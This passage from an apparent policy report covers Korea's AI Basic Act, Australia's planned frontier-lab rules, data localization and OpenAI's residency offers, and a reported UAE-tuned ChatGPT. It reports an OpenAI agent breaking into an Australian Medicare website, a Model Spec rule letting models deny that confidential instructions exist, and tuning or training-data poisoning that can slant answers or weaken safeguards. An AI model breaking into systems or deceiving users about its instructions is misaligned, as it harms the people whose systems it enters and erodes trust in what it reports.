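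The rule is also ambiguous for labs with an office in Seoul. The Act exempts companies that have a place of business in Korea, but a ministry official told Lee Na-yeon that a Korean subsidiary is not enough if the headquarters abroad runs the service. Anthropic registered even though it has a Seoul office, which it opened in June while Korean customers were worried about US export controls. At the opening, its head of international business called South Korea one of the company's fastest-growing markets, according to Lee Na-yeon's *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동* (2026). Having just hired a local sales and policy team, Anthropic has more reason than most companies to be on good terms with the ministry.

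The privacy act has a similar rule, and companies have complied with it in form while keeping regulators at a distance. The privacy commission found that 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had appointed law firms or other outside companies as their domestic representatives rather than appointing their Korean subsidiaries. Since October 2025, the act has required foreign companies with a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary.

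### A separate rule for online sellers

OpenAI will soon need a representative under a third law. The Fair Trade Commission, South Korea's competition and consumer regulator, has its own rule for foreign companies that sell to Koreans online (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*).

| | AI Basic Act | E-commerce consumer protection act |
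| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | Ministry of Science and ICT | Fair Trade Commission |
| Companies must comply from | 22 January 2026 | 21 January 2027 |
| Revenue test | 1 trillion won in total, or 10 billion won from AI | 1 trillion won in total |
| User test | 1 million a day | 1 million a month |
| Other test | An earlier fine under the Act | Serious harm to consumers after a violation and an order to hand over information |
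| Representative's work | Safety reports and high-impact AI | Consumer disputes, legal notices and investigations |

The commission also gives companies three months to adjust, but this does not postpone the deadline for appointing a representative. An official said companies that miss the deadline would face immediate investigation, a stricter position than the science ministry has taken. The commission met OpenAI, Alibaba and Temu on 28 October to explain the rule.

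### What a fine of 20 million won can compel

At November's exchange rate, 20 million won is about $15,000. A lab with revenue of $20 billion a year earns that in 24 seconds. A company that just reaches the threshold of 10 billion won in AI revenue earns that amount from AI in less than 18 hours. No fine in the Act exceeds 30 million won.

The penalty is so small that the likelihood of the ministry imposing it hardly matters, and a lab that registers may well pay its representative more than it would have paid in fines. But registration costs little compared with the revenue at stake, so the decision depends on other things, such as whether the lab wants Korean government contracts. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 expanded support for AI in the public sector and set up a scheme for confirming AI products that public bodies buy. Control over access to these buyers gives a ministry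 more influence over a lab than the fine does.

The domestic representative rule can give the ministry a reliable mailing address and a contact who must answer in Korean. It can also help the ministry obtain safety documents, which the largest labs already write for the EU and California. It cannot make a lab retrain a model or stay out of the market until the ministry is satisfied with its tests. South Korea's privacy regulator got more concessions from DeepSeek in 2025 because the company was losing new users every day during the ten weeks its app was missing from Korean app stores.

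Korean legislators have proposed both tightening and loosening the Act. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the government designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Others would reduce the burden of the law, for example by exempting simple edits such as colour correction from the labelling duty. On 6 November Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee, said that new laws from individual ministries should fit around the Basic Act so that companies can predict their obligations (Cho Byeo-ri 2026, *AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화*).

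### How much of national AI law binds anyone

Schwab and colleagues' mapping shows that even weak binding laws are unusual. The five researchers searched the official texts of twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept 101 documents, from statutes to strategies, that defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or dealt with risks specific to such models. They then extracted every provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Where a complete search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence to distinguish countries without a rule from countries that nobody had checked. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

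Only 22% of the 382 provisions are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Half of the jurisdictions have no binding AI rules of their own. In the rest, the binding rules often apply to someone other than the lab. Brazil's binding rules on risk assessment, for instance, apply to courts that use AI and to people who distribute synthetic campaign material.

Rules on testing have even less legal force, with six of 136 evaluation provisions in binding law. The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the detailed findings count Article 30 of the Korean Act as one. That article requires operators of high-impact AI to make an effort to obtain certification before launch. A duty to try is only weakly binding, which probably explains the contradiction. Article 32 does require labs to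 assess their risks, but they can do this on paper without running any particular test.

South Korea also does not require companies to report serious AI incidents to the government. Article 32 requires an internal company system for handling accidents. Schwab and colleagues found a reporting provision only in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, which ask banks and other financial companies to tell their supervisor. A lab whose model broke into a Korean company's network would not have to tell the ministry under the Act, although the ministry was consulting on a notice for the largest models that might narrow this gap.

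The figures measure only the text of the rules, not how they work in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even though Japan has no binding AI law. Counting provisions also gives a strict duty the same weight as a vague one. The four subjects come partly from the EU's own Act, so the EU was bound to score well. The team used AI translation to help read the Korean texts, though it had experts resolve the differences.

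### Australia's proposed rules for frontier labs

Australia was a typical case when Schwab and colleagues finished their study. It had 45 provisions, many of them advisory. More than half of its provisions on evaluation came from New South Wales, a state whose rules bind only its own agencies.

In September 2026 Australia's federal government disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government thought OpenAI had not disclosed enough and commissioned a rapid review. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced mandatory standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, with a new regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

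Under the plan, companies would have to assess risks, report incidents to the government quickly, secure their models during development and deployment, and let independent evaluators test them. White writes in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that companies would also have to disclose their safety and security frameworks. Xinhua reports that the review also asked the government to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

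Australia's planned duties for frontier AI firms are not yet law. They will form part of a wider bill on AI standards, which the government announced in July. It expected then to bring the bill to parliament in early 2027 (ACS, *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*), but in November it had set no date (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). The size of the fines will matter most. Australia has about half as many people as South Korea, and if it copies the Korean fines, labs will have little financial reason to comply.

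### Copying the EU's model or its vocabulary

On a quick reading, South Korea and Australia look like examples of the de jure Brussels effect, in which governments copy EU rules into their own law.

| | EU | South Korea | Australia (proposed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | From 10²⁶ operations, if two other conditions hold | The most advanced models |
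| Risk assessment | Required | Required | Required |
| Testing | By the lab | No firm duty | By independent evaluators |
| Incident reports | To the AI Office | No duty in the Act | To the government |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won | Not announced |

South Korea's AI Basic Act adopted much of the structure of the EU's AI Act but little of its force. The Korean threshold for the largest models matches California's, and Korean firms have had duties for high-impact AI since January 2026, while the EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules to December 2027. It is therefore hard to say that South Korea is simply following the EU. Choi Kyoung-jin, who heads South Korea's association for AI law, said the government might consult the EU's detailed criteria when it amends the provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI (Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo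 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화*). This is one scholar's forecast, and it concerns uses of AI more than the models.

Other countries have also borrowed mainly from the part of the EU AI Act that regulates how AI is used, so their laws put little pressure on labs. Schwab and colleagues found that, outside South Korea, governments adopted the EU's category of high-risk systems, and that no government adopted its separate category for general-purpose models by name.

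Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would impose mandatory duties on AI providers, but none has passed. Chile's is the clearest attempt to copy the EU Act. An expert told the researchers that the government's text closely followed the Act, and that universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at the hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Bradford's theory holds that exporters lobby for this kind of copying, but in Chile companies opposed it.

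Australia differs in wanting independent evaluators, which the EU AI Act does not require. It seems to want them because of a break-in on its own systems, not because it admired the European law. This could affect labs more than any clause copied from that law, because a lab can send the Australian regulator the same framework it wrote for Brussels but would have to let outsiders test the model it sells everywhere.

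## Data localization laws and OpenAI's regional hosting

Data localization laws cover the data that customers put into a model. They can require a lab to keep records inside a country or even to run the model there. Labs have responded by selling organisations two options. Data residency keeps a customer's stored data in a chosen region. Inference residency also keeps the computation that turns a prompt into an answer in that region.

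### Laws that make customers ask for local hosting

India requires payment companies to store all their payment data only in India. Its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, issued the rule in April 2018 and gave companies six months to comply. It later clarified that they may process a payment abroad if they delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. In 2021 it barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from signing up new customers in India because they had not complied. Mastercard's ban lasted eleven months.

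The GDPR does not require personal data to stay in the EU, but it sets conditions on sending it elsewhere. The European Commission can declare that a country protects data adequately, or the exporter can sign standard contract clauses and check that local law will not undermine them. The EU's highest court struck down the Commission's arrangements for transfers to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, largely because of American surveillance powers. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to a third arrangement, from 2023, in September 2025, and the French legislator who brought the case appealed. A European company that keeps its data in Europe would be less affected if the third arrangement were also struck down.

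By contrast, India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets companies send personal data anywhere except to countries that the government restricts. Rules published in November 2025 also let the government name types of personal data that "significant data fiduciaries" must keep in India. These are companies that the government designates because of the volume or sensitivity of their data. Most duties under the rules begin in May 2027. The Act leaves stricter sector rules in place, such as the one on payments.

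Sector rules are often the strictest because they cover processing as well as storage. A 2019 UAE law forbids health providers to store, process or transfer patients' data outside the country, apart from exceptions set by ministerial decision. Australia's My Health Records Act forbids the operators of the national health record system to hold or process records abroad. To use a model on patient data, a hospital under a law like these needs the model to run in the country. In the UAE, localization requirements are spreading across government, healthcare and finance, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*.

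In the EU, debate increasingly centers on who controls the company that holds the data. France gives its SecNumCloud security label only to cloud providers that are protected from non-European law, and limits any single non-European shareholder to 24%. It wanted a similar condition in an EU-wide certificate, but drafters removed it in 2024 after other governments objected. In October 2025 the Commission published a framework for scoring cloud suppliers on sovereignty, written for a tender worth up to 180 million euros. It had also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly to guide public purchasing. No EU-wide law yet requires a ministry or company to choose a European cloud.

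### What OpenAI keeps in the region

OpenAI first offered regional data storage in Europe (*Introducing data residency in Europe*, 2025) and added Japan, India, Singapore and South Korea three months later (*Introducing data residency in Asia*, 2025). By the end of October 2025 it offered storage in ten regions. Only organisations can choose a region, and OpenAI limited the offer to eligible customers of its API and of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, its plans for large organisations and universities (*Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*, 2025).

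OpenAI began running its models in customers' regions later than it began storing data there, and in fewer places. When it widened its storage options in November 2025, it offered inference residency only in the United States, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*. It added Europe for ChatGPT in January 2026 and listed the UAE by June.

| Region | Stores customers' data | Runs the model |
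| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Yes | Yes |
| Europe (EEA and Switzerland) | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes, for some models |
| Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | Yes | No |

In the seven storage-only countries, OpenAI can process a customer's prompt elsewhere. It reserves the right to hold content temporarily outside the region while it delivers the service, and some of its caching keeps content there for up to 24 hours. That is very close to the limit India's central bank set for payment data. An Indian payment company could probably use the service lawfully, but it would have to check how long its data stays abroad rather than rely on the word "residency".

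Inference residency has gaps as well. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* promises only that the graphics processors running the model will be in the region. Ordinary processors elsewhere may still extract the text from an uploaded PDF or Word file, route requests and check logins. Account details, billing records and usage statistics may also leave the region, and anything the customer sends to a web search or an outside app leaves too. If a hospital in Abu Dhabi uploads a patient's file, the text could therefore be extracted abroad, which the 2019 health law seems to forbid unless an exception applies. Organisations that buy ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's marketplace can get inference residency only in the United States.

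Customers with data residency also lose some functions. OpenAI disables its integration with Apple Intelligence, custom chatbots built by third parties, and features still in testing. Members of these workspaces can share their own custom chatbots only with users in the same region.

OpenAI's monitoring for misuse conflicts with data residency too. By default, OpenAI logs API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. API customers who choose a region outside the United States must first get approval for stricter privacy controls, most of which keep their content out of those logs. OpenAI gives monitoring priority in ChatGPT Business, its plan for smaller companies. It keeps a copy of every prompt and response in the United States for a limited time, whatever region the customer picks, as it explains in *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*.

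### The model gap in the UAE

UAE customers can choose to have OpenAI's models run locally, but they don't get the same models that way as customers elsewhere. OpenAI often revises its help page on residency, and copies from four dates in 2026 list the models it offered with UAE inference residency. The table compares these with the newest model available to paying customers without that restriction. The last column shows the time between the release dates of the newest model in each group.

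| Date in 2026 | Under UAE inference residency | Newest on general sale | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 June | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | 133 days |
| 31 August | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.6 | 210 days |
| 30 October | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Terra | 109 days |
| 26 November | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra | About four months |

In early June, OpenAI offered only GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in the UAE. Elsewhere, GPT-5.5 Instant was already the standard model for large organisations, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. The gap widened when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, as covered in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), but kept the UAE on GPT-5.2 through August.

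The improvement in October was smaller than the table suggests. OpenAI had by then added GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but Luna is the fastest and cheapest model in its family, not the strongest. The rest of the market had moved to a new generation. GPT-6 Astra appeared on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), and five days later AWS announced that businesses could buy it through Amazon's cloud (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, GPT-6.1 Terra, which began rolling out on 26 October, does not support UAE inference residency.

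By late November the UAE had all three GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, the most powerful. OpenAI had also removed image generation and ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, from the list of unsupported features. Internal search, improved memory, the newest voice mode and shared workspace agents were still unsupported. Developers had less access than ChatGPT users. API rules dated three days earlier let them run only Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 in the UAE.

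A gap in days is an imperfect measure of capability, since a newer model can be smaller and weaker than an older one. The gap also applies only to customers who turn on inference residency. People and companies in the UAE can use the newest models without it, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* treats country availability separately from inference residency. The delay therefore affects the hospitals, banks and ministries that need local processing, which get an assistant about four months out of date.

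European customers can use almost all of OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which they can run on European processors. The restrictions there concern speed, such as the lack of Astra's faster processing mode. Fewer models are available in the seven regions where OpenAI offers local storage but not local processing. API customers who want their data stored in Japan or India cannot use GPT-6.1 Sol or Terra, because OpenAI supports those models only with American or European data residency.

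OpenAI has not explained why the UAE waits. A likely reason is that each model needs its own group of processors, and a small region has too few customers to keep many groups busy. A global service can also use processors that are idle at night in one region to serve people in another time zone, which a national service cannot. In the decision rule, local inference has a high duplication cost, D, for each additional model.

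Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* suggests that the UAE got inference residency because few markets have enough business demand and infrastructure to justify it. OpenAI and its partners are building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing hub in Abu Dhabi. India has far more people and a strict rule on payment data, but that rule covers storage, which OpenAI offers there.

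### Prices and other labs

OpenAI doesn't charge ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers extra for data residency. API customers who use it pay 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

Anthropic introduced a similar surcharge in February 2026, charging customers of its own API 10% more to restrict inference to the United States. The API had no such option for Europe at that time. European companies that wanted regional processing for Claude bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which already had data centres there.

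Those cloud companies can localize faster than a lab can. In November 2025 Microsoft promised in-country processing for its Copilot office assistant, which relies heavily on OpenAI's models. The promise covered Australia, India, Japan and the United Kingdom by the end of the year, and eleven more countries during 2026. A year later, OpenAI's own service still offered only data storage in the first four countries. This suggests that the obstacle is the cost of computing capacity, and that a country with plenty of data centres can get local inference without passing a law.

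### US legal orders reach servers abroad

Storing data in Abu Dhabi or Frankfurt does not remove it from American jurisdiction. The 2018 CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it. The law ended a dispute in which Microsoft had refused to give American investigators emails stored in Ireland. Investigators still need a warrant to get the content of recent messages, and in some cases a provider can ask a court to cancel a demand that conflicts with foreign law.

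Microsoft has acknowledged the limits of local hosting. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a senior legal executive at Microsoft France, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

A 2025 court order against OpenAI showed that such legal power extends beyond criminal investigations. In *The New York Times*' copyright case, a judge in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts and many API customers for several months. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and customers with a zero-retention agreement. These exemptions depended on the type of contract customers had with OpenAI rather than where the servers were.

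Hosting data in the UAE may involve two American companies, OpenAI and Microsoft. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI would store the data in Microsoft's data centres there. Customers can encrypt stored content with their own keys, but OpenAI supports key services only from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so customers with another supplier must copy their keys to one of the three. The customer's key also cannot protect a prompt while the model is processing it, because the model needs the prompt in unencrypted form.

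Companies have begun to sell "sovereign clouds" that address some of these problems. Amazon opened a European one in Germany in January 2026, with separate German companies and staff who live in the EU, although Amazon still owns it. S3NS, which uses Google's technology but is controlled by the French defence group Thales, received the SecNumCloud label in December 2025. Its European ownership gives it a better defence against orders from American authorities. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement for the German public sector in September 2025. It would offer its models through Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP that runs on Microsoft technology.

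Under these offers, a French or German operator can refuse to hand over records, but it still depends on American companies for software updates and new models, which US export controls can cut off. Each additional site also holds another copy of the model's weights, which the lab must keep secure.

### US pressure against localization

The United States has long opposed data localization in its trade policy. Its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars members from requiring companies to locate computing facilities in their territory as a condition of doing business there. The Biden administration weakened this position in October 2023, when it stopped backing similar rules at the World Trade Organization to give Congress more room to regulate technology companies.

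The second Trump administration has pushed much harder against data localization laws. A February 2025 presidential memorandum listed foreign limits on cross-border data flows among the practices that could justify tariffs. In February 2026, Reuters reported on a State Department cable instructing American diplomats to lobby against data sovereignty laws, partly because such laws would limit AI and cloud services.

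Some governments have made concessions on data transfers in trade negotiations with the United States. In July 2025 Indonesia agreed to recognise the United States as a country that protects personal data adequately. In November that year South Korea promised to make it easier to transfer personal and location data abroad. The tariff threat behind these promises weakened in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs, but the administration can still use other trade laws to impose them.

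In India, by contrast, the central bank kept its payment rule despite lobbying by American card companies and senators in 2018, and it penalized companies that broke the rule. So pressure does not always work, at least against a large market whose regulator can stop a company from taking new customers. Washington is already defending its labs against data rules, as Leicht forecast, but the results have varied by country.

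### What localization costs and what it buys

Economists have mostly found that localization is expensive. In *The Costs of Data Localisation* (2014), Bauer and colleagues at ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, estimated that the restrictions then proposed or in force would lower GDP by 0.1% in India and 0.4% in the EU. They estimated losses of 0.8% and 1.1% if localization were required in every sector. In 2021 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank with funding from technology companies, compared countries on an index of data restrictions. It associated a one-point increase in a country's score with a 7% fall in trade and a 2.9% fall in productivity over five years.

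Both estimates predate ChatGPT and depend on models and on indexes that the researchers built themselves. The countries that restrict data also differ in other ways that affect growth. A study by Leviathan Security (2015), which is closer to what a buyer of computing would face, estimated that some localization laws would make local companies pay 30% to 60% more for it. OpenAI's 10% surcharge is well below that range, perhaps because cloud companies have since built data centres in many more countries. But the surcharge doesn't account for delays in getting a better model, which could matter more than the surcharge to a bank that competes with foreign ones.

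The main argument for localization is that it gives regulators access to data. The Reserve Bank wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to payment records, which is easier to enforce when a company cannot claim a conflict with another country's law. Local storage also helps courts obtain evidence after a data breach. Requiring companies to build locally can bring in data centres and some of the bargaining power that Leicht thinks middle powers should seek.

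Critics reply that the same access helps governments spy on their own citizens. *Data Nationalism* (2015), by Anupam Chander and Uyên Lê, argues that localization makes domestic surveillance easier and does little to stop foreign intelligence agencies, which operate abroad anyway. This objection is strongest where courts are weak, and it is especially strong for chatbots, because people tell them things that would never appear in a payment record.

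A local storage requirement like India's is fairly cheap for labs and gives the regulator most of what it wants. Requiring the model to run locally is much more burdensome because customers get older models with fewer features, and it adds little supervisory access. It mainly protects prompts from interception and foreign courts during processing, and an American lab remains subject to American law under either rule. A government mainly worried about the US government would do better to require European-style limits on provider ownership for its most sensitive work, or to run an open-weight model on its own machines, even if that model may not be the best available.

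## A ChatGPT tuned for the UAE government

Running a model in a local data centre does not change how it answers. In February 2026 the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was also preparing a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates that would answer differently. This is the clearest known plan for a regional variant of a frontier model. By early December 2026 OpenAI had not announced its release.

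### The plan

Amrani (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, quotes Semafor's report that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, to adapt ChatGPT to the UAE's language, political outlook and limits on speech. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the UAE government would use this version.

The evidence that the UAE wanted the chatbot to follow a political line is weaker. The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, cites only one unnamed source, who said the UAE wanted a line consistent with the monarchy's. The tuned version would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. The global ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE, adapted to local law, and would notify users when content broke that law.

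G42 is closely tied to the UAE government. Its leader, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and national security adviser, and he also heads the country's largest sovereign wealth fund.

Amrani wondered why the UAE did not use one of the several models it had developed itself. Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, launched an Arabic model for businesses called Siraj in July 2026 (Al Bayan, 2026, *«إنسبشن 42» تطلق نموذج «سراج» باللغة العربية*). In October, Inception42 and an Abu Dhabi university presented Jais 3, which can transcribe the dialects of 19 Arab countries (Arafa, 2026, *Talking your language*). The likely reason is that these models are weaker than OpenAI's. Tuning a frontier model gives a government the local behaviour it wants without the loss of ability.

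### What OpenAI has delivered since

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who witnessed the signing of four agreements with OpenAI. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a state news agency text, describes all four and mentions no tuned chatbot. The national oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's models in its operations, and the sovereign investor Mubadala will use them to analyse investments. Inception42 and OpenAI agreed to promote AI in government, business and education for five years.

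The government agreement comes closest to the February plan. The emirate is translating some of its regulations into a form AI systems can read so that OpenAI's models can help officials check permit applications. The first pilot covers food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). This also adapts a model to a country, but officials can check the adaptation because the local content is in the regulations, not in the model's weights.

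Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports that only this pilot exists so far. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, Essaid (2026) cites a senior Abu Dhabi official who said the partnership began in early 2026. The date fits Semafor's story but does not prove that the two projects are the same.

Civil servants have also received other AI tools. In July the emirate made Microsoft 365 Copilot its standard assistant and raised the number of licences to 35,000, according to the Department of Government Enablement (2026). At the federal level, Inception42 planned to begin installing AI agents between July and September and to automate half of government operations within two years (The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government* (2026)).

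OpenAI may have dropped the tuned ChatGPT, postponed it or supplied it without an announcement. Governments have little reason to publicise internal tools, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that OpenAI hasn't supplied it. The five-year agreement covers government use and could still lead to such a version.

### Four ways to make a model answer differently by country

A lab can adapt a model's behaviour to a country by four methods, listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

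| Method | What it changes | Reliability | Can an outsider detect it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | The instructions a model reads before a conversation | Works in most chats, can fail under pressure | Sometimes, by comparing copies with different instructions |
| Filters | Which prompts and answers get through | Good for names and set phrases, poor for paraphrases | Usually, because an answer is missing |
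| Post-training | The model's habits | Extends to new questions, sometimes in unintended ways | Only with many matched questions |
| Separate training | What the model knows | Strong on omitted facts, but at the cost of general ability | Hardest, because there is no original to compare |

A system prompt is text the model processes before the user's first message. For accounts in one country, OpenAI could add instructions to use Emirati Arabic or avoid a topic, and change them within minutes. The model sometimes doesn't follow such instructions, particularly when a user works hard to get around them.

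Asking the chatbot about its instructions is a poor test. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells models to protect instructions marked as confidential, even by denying that they exist if a refusal would give them away. Researchers can instead compare the chatbot's answer to a question with the answer from the API, where customers write their own instructions. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI can insert messages there too without the customer's knowledge.

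Filters are separate programs that check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. X's country-by-country block on some Grok images probably worked this way. A filter can detect a ruler's name but may miss a nickname or block a harmless history question. Filters alone could not produce the political line that Semafor's source described, because they can remove unwelcome answers but cannot write flattering ones.

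Post-training could produce a ChatGPT tuned for the UAE government. OpenAI reportedly chose this method because it is cheaper than training a model again. Engineers show a finished model thousands of sample conversations and adjust its weights until its answers resemble the samples. The model then applies the pattern to questions the samples don't cover. For example, it may learn to mention a government's achievements first without being explicitly instructed to.

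The tuned model may also learn something its trainers did not intend. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Tuning may also weaken a model's safeguards. Outsiders see only slightly different answers, with no hidden text to find or missing answer to notice. The tuning must be redone for each new model, and OpenAI released several generations in 2026.

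Separate training means building a model from scratch on chosen data. A model cannot repeat a document that was not in its training data, and extra material from one side can tilt its answers. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites Waight and colleagues (2026), who found Chinese state-coordinated media in training datasets and showed that further training on it can shift a model's responses. A frontier lab is very unlikely to repeat a full training run for one government, but a country with its own smaller models can choose their training data.

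Under the decision rule from the first section, a political line that favours one monarchy would lead to a variant of the model for the same reason that the hypothetical filter on political topics would.

### OpenAI's localization policy

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme offering governments "customized ChatGPT" for their citizens (OpenAI, 2025). The company presented it as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defined partly as preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The programme's first partner was the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* nevertheless describes the programme as "rooted in democratic values".

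On 6 February 2026, as the UAE plan became public, OpenAI explained in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) how far it would adapt its models. Its red lines apply to every deployment, including those for governments. They prohibit severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance, manipulation or exclusion that targets particular people or happens at scale, and uses that erode participation in civic life. OpenAI also promises to protect privacy.

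OpenAI makes stricter promises about products it offers directly to consumers. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. It must also mark any information it adds.

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI encourages but does not require companies that use its API, and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow these stricter promises. The tuned UAE version was for the government, so the promises would probably be optional there too.

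### The policy applied to the UAE's reported aims

| Reported aim | Tuned version for the government | ChatGPT for consumers in the UAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emirati Arabic | Allowed | Allowed |
| Leaving out content that local law forbids | Allowed, with disclosure encouraged | Allowed if each answer discloses it |
| A line close to the monarchy's | Not clearly ruled out, unless it amounts to manipulation | Forbidden |

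OpenAI's policy does least to prevent the most controversial aim, a model that favours the government. OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that a customer can override with an explicit instruction. In one Model Spec example, a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action. The model should comply, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A ministry could likewise tell the model to argue for the government's positions.

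In March 2026 OpenAI added a pledge never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in "first-party deployments like ChatGPT". The pledge covers only system messages, and OpenAI reportedly planned to use fine-tuning for the government's version. A generous reader could still apply the pledge to system messages in that version, since it is also ChatGPT and the pledge does not mention consumers.

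The red line against manipulation is the remaining barrier, and how strongly it applies would depend on who used the chatbot. An official who knows that a government assistant reflects government policy is in much the same position as one reading a ministry handbook. If the government used the same model to answer the public's questions about politics and did not disclose the model's slant, OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that this was not manipulation at scale. The promise about civic participation is difficult to apply in a country that bans political parties.

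Even the consumer rules contain a conflict. The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law punishes people who mock the state or its rulers online. If OpenAI complied by removing criticism of the rulers and adding a notice, it would keep its promise of disclosure, but an answer containing only praise would still change the balance of facts. The October 2025 Model Spec resolves this conflict with an explicit exception for legal compliance. How far OpenAI can localize ChatGPT therefore depends partly on each country's speech laws, with stricter laws permitting more changes.

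The Model Spec also has a section called "No topic is off limits", which gives the Tiananmen Square massacre as an example of a subject that a model should discuss fully. OpenAI classes this principle as a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the document, and does not bar localization from overriding guidelines. Declining to discuss a subject might therefore break a less binding rule than giving a slanted answer about it.

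### The Estonian student pilot

In February 2026, OpenAI was also testing a localized ChatGPT for students in Estonia. It is part of ChatGPT Edu and incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI has published almost nothing else about it.

The two projects have similar rules despite their very different purposes. ChatGPT Edu is an organisational subscription, so the stricter consumer promises are apparently optional for the Estonian pilot too. Estonian users are protected mainly because students can show an odd answer to a parent, teacher or journalist, who can compare it with ordinary ChatGPT and complain publicly. Emirati civil servants would take a greater risk by sharing one.

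A curriculum can also affect the content of an answer. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which the Russian government disputes. A model that follows the curriculum presents one side as fact. Historians outside Russia overwhelmingly agree with the Estonian account, which is a good reason to judge a localized answer by the evidence rather than by how many governments accept it.

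### How answers already differ by language and country

Ordinary models also answer political questions differently depending on the language. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) found an early sign of this when they asked ChatGPT to estimate deaths in armed conflicts and compared its answers in Arabic and Hebrew, and in Turkish and Kurdish. Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, extended this approach to 112 languages in September 2026.

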